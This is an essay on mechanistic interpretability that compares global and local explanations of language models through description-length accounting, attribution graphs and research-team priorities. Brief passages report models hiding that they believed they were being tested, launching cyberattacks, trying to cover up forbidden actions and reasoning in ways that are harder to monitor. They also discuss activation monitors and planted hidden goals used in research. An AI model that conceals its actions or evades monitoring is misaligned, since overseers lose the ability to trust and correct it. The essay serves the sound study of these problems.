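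The same limit can be used to judge dictionaries. The CLT for Gemma-2-2B is about 33 times as large as the network. If all its parameters counted as free parameters of the explanation, at the same precision as the network's weights, their surprise alone would be far above the limit for full understanding. But surprise accounting adds nothing to the total for steps that don't depend on the network's particular weights, and it is unclear how much of a trained dictionary should count as free. ARC has suggested that an explanation's free parameters might take a form similar to a sparse autoencoder, trained alongside the network to minimise total surprise.

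Such an explanation would not have to be readable, because an algorithm would use it to estimate the network's behaviour. ARC expects that it could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. The standard therefore tests whether an explanation accounts for a network's performance, but not whether a person could learn anything from it.

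## Whether understanding needs a short global description or only short local ones

A complete explanation of a language model could be as long as the model itself and no easier to read. Some researchers still want a global description, a single account that holds for every input and is short enough to learn from. Others think it is enough to have short local descriptions, each covering one behaviour or even one prompt, and that the library of parts they draw on can be any size.

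### The two positions

The argument for a global description is that an account shorter than the list of cases it covers has to use something the cases share, which may well extend to cases nobody has looked at. Someone who has explained a hundred prompts separately may still have no idea what the network will do with the next one.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example from addition. A latent or neuron that takes two numbers as input adds a contribution from each before applying its nonlinearity. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If it is active on the first two sums, it must also be active on at least one of the others. No single latent can therefore detect a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers, so the network needs an intermediate step. This argument takes a few lines and covers every pair of numbers without requiring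 any prompts to be run.

Claims that a network never does something need a description that covers all of its behavior. Suppose researchers examine 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no deception. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. At a million conversations a day, up to about 3,000 could still involve deception. Explaining each of the 1,000 conversations in detail doesn't lower this limit unless the explanations identify something that also holds in the other conversations.

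Local explanations can also miss inactive latents that matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" latents, and latents for familiar people and topics suppress them. To explain why the model makes up an answer, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" latents are off, but an attribution graph shows only active latents. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant inactive latents by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This works when researchers know which prompts to compare. Finding the important latents among tens of millions of inactive ones without knowing that is an open problem.

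The argument for local descriptions is that people ask about particular cases. An engineer, for example, may want to know why a model refused one request. A lawyer with one case reads only the statutes that apply to it, however long the whole legal code is. If a dictionary works the same way, its total length matters mainly to whoever has to produce it. Ameisen and colleagues defend cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) in this way, arguing that the effort of training one is spread over all its later uses.

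A local description may also be more accurate, because some networks may have no short general procedure. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, one group of latents computes the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. Almost no latent represents the full answer until the last layers. The network doesn't use the method taught in schools, even though that method is a much shorter description of addition.

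### What each question costs

The local position becomes more precise if the library is counted separately from the entries that a question uses. With a library of M bits and Q questions, the average description length is

bits per question = M/Q + names + labels + connections + corrections

Names identify the entries, labels explain them, connections state how strongly they affect one another, and corrections supply what the entries miss.

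If a question uses 55 latents from the largest CLT for the 18-layer network, their labels take 9,900 bits, using the earlier figures of 15 words per label and 12 bits per word. Labels for all 10 million latents take 1.8 billion bits, which averages 9,900 bits per question over about 182,000 questions. The CLT's parameters take about 6.6 trillion bits at 16 bits each, if the network's vectors have 4,096 numbers. Reaching the same average for the parameters would take about 660 million questions.

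A reader who wants one answer has to read only the 55 labels, so a measure of reading effort can fairly leave out the library. A measure of understanding can also leave it out if the library's entries existed before the question and mean the same thing in every answer. A lookup table that gains an entry for each new prompt fails this condition, because each entry records a single result instead of a rule that applies to other prompts.

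One way to detect a lookup table is to count how many different latents people need as they ask more questions. Suppose a reader asks 1,000 questions, and each answer uses 50 latents. If the answers draw on 2,000 different latents, the reader learns an average of two new labels per question and uses each label 25 times. If they draw on 40,000, the reader learns 40 new labels per question and rarely uses one again. Ameisen and colleagues' test with the word "during" suggests that reuse can be low, and that enlarging the library may reduce it further.

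Even when we don't count the library toward description length, we should still count the names. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares interpretability to a 2009 brain-imaging experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations, and a standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis had tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed to respond by chance.

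Searching a large dictionary carries the same risk. Among 10 million latents, a coincidence with odds of one in 10 million should turn up about once. Naming one of those latents takes about 23 bits, so if someone picks a latent because it fits a story, the fit should be surprising by more than 23 bits. Counting the bits used to name a latent toward the length of an explanation therefore roughly corrects for multiple tests.

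Natural language autoencoders are an extreme case of short local descriptions that depend on a large global one. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. A 100-word explanation would take about 1,200 bits. Both models start as copies of the network under study, so together they are about twice its size.

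A reader can follow the description without understanding either model, but has to trust both. A researcher can check a latent's label by looking at other passages where the latent is active. A description written for a single vector can't be checked this way, and the training rewards accurate reconstruction without directly rewarding faithful or readable text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found, however, that the descriptions became more informative over training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the team supported these findings with independent methods. Such evidence can justify using the descriptions, but an explanation that includes the two models still isn't short.

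### One prompt at several lengths

Attribution graphs show the tradeoff between how short a local explanation is and how much it leaves out. Even for a short prompt, a full graph can have millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by keeping the nodes with the most influence on the output, and count everything they remove as error. They pruned the graph for one acronym prompt to four sizes.

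The last two columns of the table are calculated, not taken from the paper. They are upper limits, because the calculation treats every node as a latent with a 15-word label and connects it to all later nodes, with 8 bits for each connection's strength.

| Nodes kept | Completeness | Bits for labels | Bits for connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 | 4,860 | 2,808 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 | 9,900 | 11,880 |
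| 137 | 0.83 | 24,660 | 74,528 |
| 236 | 0.87 | 42,480 | 221,840 |

The relationship between node count and completeness can be treated as a rate-distortion curve, with the number of nodes as the rate and the missing completeness as the distortion. Each added node raises completeness by about 0.43 percentage points between 27 and 55 nodes, but by only 0.04 points between 137 and 236. A reader who wants the main causes can therefore stop early, while someone who needs to rule out a minor cause has to read a much larger graph. Adding more latents can't bring completeness to 1, because the original error nodes remain.

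Counting nodes makes the longer graphs look simpler than they are. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of nodes, so above about 46 nodes the connections could take more bits than the labels. Pruning typically cuts the number of connections about 500-fold and the number of nodes tenfold, but Ameisen and colleagues say that a pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

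The diagrams that people read are even shorter, because researchers group latents by hand. For example, the 18-layer network completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three latents respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's initial D matters here, so the researchers put the three latents in one box. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method could produce all the groups they needed.

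Such a group is specific to one prompt. On a prompt about Michael Jordan, the group for Jordan includes a latent that activates more strongly on the word "synergy". Calling it a Michael Jordan latent is reasonable there but would mislead someone who saw it elsewhere. This weakens the case for leaving out the library, because part of the explanation is written for that prompt and isn't shared with other questions.

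The pruning curve doesn't cover these final diagrams either. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the output a diagram accounts for, because diagrams often leave out necessary but dull parts, such as latents that recognise a maths problem. Leaving these out is sensible for a reader who already knows the prompt is a maths problem, but it means nobody has measured the error of the shortest explanations.

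The choice of dictionary also changes the length of the graph. On the capital-cities prompt, the average path from the input to the output has 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. A long chain takes longer to read and is easier to break, since one missing latent stops the researcher from tracing it any further back. But in the longer graph for Copenhagen, Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and the two kinds then reinforce each other over several layers. This exchange may be part of how the network works, and the CLT's graph doesn't show it.

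### From one prompt to many

Ameisen and colleagues describe the field's "North Star" as units and connections that people can interpret and that hold for all inputs, and say that their own local graphs fall short of it. A transcoder's fixed connections should in principle provide such a description. This works in some cases, such as a latent for harmful requests that receives input from latents for many specific kinds of harm. But they found most of these connections hard to understand, because of interference and because the connections leave out effects that pass through attention.

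Describing one domain is a compromise between the two positions. For two-digit addition, the researchers could examine all 10,000 problems and test their account by changing latents. On 36 + 59, they reversed the latents for a first number ending in 6, and the network answered 98 instead of 95. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the latents for the 9 should have given the last digit of 6 + 6, for an answer of 92, but the network answered 91. Their account was therefore good enough to predict which part of the answer would change, but not always what it would change to.

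A mechanism can also hold across a family of prompts. In November 2025, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported on 129 two-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Harm-detection and refusal latents were together reducing the model's attention to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal latent brought accuracy back to 93%. Calculated from the percentages, this corrected about 58 of 67 mistakes, assuming it made no correct answers wrong.

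A description of one latent and one effect on attention thus explains most of the errors on 129 prompts, and it is far shorter than 129 graphs. This fits 2026 work by Arora and colleagues, in which rescaling one neuron had the same effect on most of 50 questions about state capitals. But both sets of questions follow a narrow format. The Anthropic team measured the 93% on the dataset it had built to study the effect, so we can't infer from it whether the same latent makes the model withhold information in an ordinary conversation.

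In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues tested whether patterns in attribution graphs carry over between subjects. They made these graphs for the reasoning steps that Llama 3.1 8B writes. They summarized each graph with statistics, such as the number of latents left after pruning and how densely they connect, and trained a classifier on these statistics to tell correct steps from incorrect ones.

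The classifier's score is how often it rates a random incorrect step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one, so guessing scores 50%.

| Steps tested | Classifier trained on the same subject | Best method without graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Logic with true and false | 75.9% | 58.8% |
| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% |
| School maths word problems | 70.2% | 62.6% |

The graphs contain information about errors that the simpler methods miss. But the classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 57.0% on word problems, lower than the best method that doesn't use graphs. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors look different in different subjects. This is a reason not to generalise from a few graphs, but it doesn't show that the mechanisms differ, because the classifier uses only the overall shape of a graph. Two graphs with different shapes could share the few latents that cause an error.

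There may also be no single explanation to generalise. Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations can fit the same observations equally well, and argue that this contributes to false discoveries and poor generalisation. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against specific alternatives. A graph of one prompt gives little basis for choosing between alternatives. Testing the same explanation on many prompts eliminates some of them, so even someone interested in only one prompt has a reason to look at others.

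### Whether a language model could fit in a manual

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that large models resist compression into human terms. If they are right, the search for a short global description will fail no matter how good the dictionaries become.

A commenter on the online post *In defense of probably wrong mechanistic models* suggested quantifying such claims by counting the bits a person needs to explain a given level of performance. The fewer bits needed, the simpler the network is in human terms. Suppose a network with 100 billion parameters has a prediction loss of 2 nats per token, and a 300-kilobyte manual explains how it gets its loss down to 2.5. At 16 bits per parameter, the network would be about 670,000 times as large as the manual.

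As a global description, the manual in this example would have to explain better predictions than GPT-2's, though GPT-2 has a loss of 3.3 and takes up about 830 times as much space as the manual. This comparison is rough, since the texts and tokens may differ. The manual could be so short only by relying on what the reader already knows about language and the world. The commenter allows for this by measuring length relative to human knowledge, but that knowledge helps only where the network's concepts resemble ours.

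Much of the knowledge in a language model can't be compressed. No rule produces the capitals of all countries, so any complete description of the model has to list them. There might still be a short description of how the network looks up a capital and uses it in a sentence. The complete description would then have a short general part and a long list of facts, so incompressibility is a stronger argument against a short description of the whole network than against a short description of its mechanisms.

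Participants in the same discussion disagreed about whether even the mechanisms are simple. One had gone into biology expecting organisms to be hopelessly messy, found them much less so, and thought the same was happening with neural networks. The commenter with the manual had not had that experience in interpretability research and suspected that people's views came mostly from their prior assumptions.

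Some researchers still think full reverse-engineering is possible. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata works at Goodfire and helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition, but now attributes most of the apparent mess in those networks to poor tools and flawed network design. After changes to the design of an old image-recognition network that kept its size and training data the same, at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

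For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, where a pole is a neuron's positive or negative side. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that seem to do unrelated things started with one and extended it. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who knows this history can describe the neuron in one sentence instead of listing the things it detects.

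If this is right, the network itself is the library, and no second one is needed. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons, so 15-word labels for both poles of each would total about 49 million words. Reading them would take less than two working years at the speed assumed earlier, compared with 15 years for the largest CLT on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Between 66,000 and 131,000 poles would still be unexplained.

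Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and the percentages come from preliminary audits. The percentages depend on how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it, and on what counts as one job. Even with a label for every neuron, someone would still have to explain how the neurons work together, which is where the global connections of CLTs became hard to follow.

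The pseudonymous blogger testingthewaters (2026), replying in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes this research and cites a related Goodfire study. In networks that use only some of their MLPs for each token, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. But the blogger also recalls that researchers originally wanted to reverse-engineer language models to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen, perhaps even in models nobody had yet built. An average over ordinary text can't show that this is possible, because the discarded activations might matter a great deal on the rare inputs where a model behaves dangerously.

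### The pragmatic turn

Two of the largest interpretability teams have made full reverse-engineering a lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that the Google DeepMind team changed course because ambitious reverse-engineering had made disappointingly little progress, both in their own work and elsewhere. They also found that most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviour that now matters most, that of large models acting in complex environments and reasoning at length.

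The team now starts from a problem that matters for safety and chooses a proxy task to test whether a method helps. One such task is to discover the hidden goal of a model that researchers have trained to have one. Another is to predict which prompt changes will stop an unwanted behaviour. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda first cited Anthropic's work on whether Claude 4.5 Sonnet could detect that it was being tested.

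Nanda and colleagues have a rule against needless complexity, which they call method minimalism. Under this rule, researchers should start with the simplest methods, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and develop more complicated ones only when those fail. A dictionary with billions of parameters would therefore have to outperform simply asking the model on a useful task. The rule penalizes complexity without counting bits and avoids most of the arguments about codes and languages.

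Proxy tasks can test only for problems that someone has thought of. A method might find every hidden goal that researchers plant and still miss one that arises in another way. Supporters of a global description can fairly reply that success on such tasks is evidence about local questions. Nanda and colleagues can point out that a global description provides no protection until it exists. They recommend that more researchers, at the margin, adopt their approach, which is compatible with some people continuing the older programme.

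Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team had long aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models" by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now focuses on work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models do at several levels of detail.

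Part of the reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also misbehaved in ways that call for investigation, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. An investigator then wants to know what the model was representing when it acted, which is a local question about one event.

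Monitoring is harder to classify. Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read a model's activations directly, because written reasoning may become less reliable. Such a monitor can give a short local description for every input the model receives. This covers the inputs the model has already received without a global description, but it can't establish in advance that a behaviour will never occur. The monitor must also be accurate on the rare inputs that matter.
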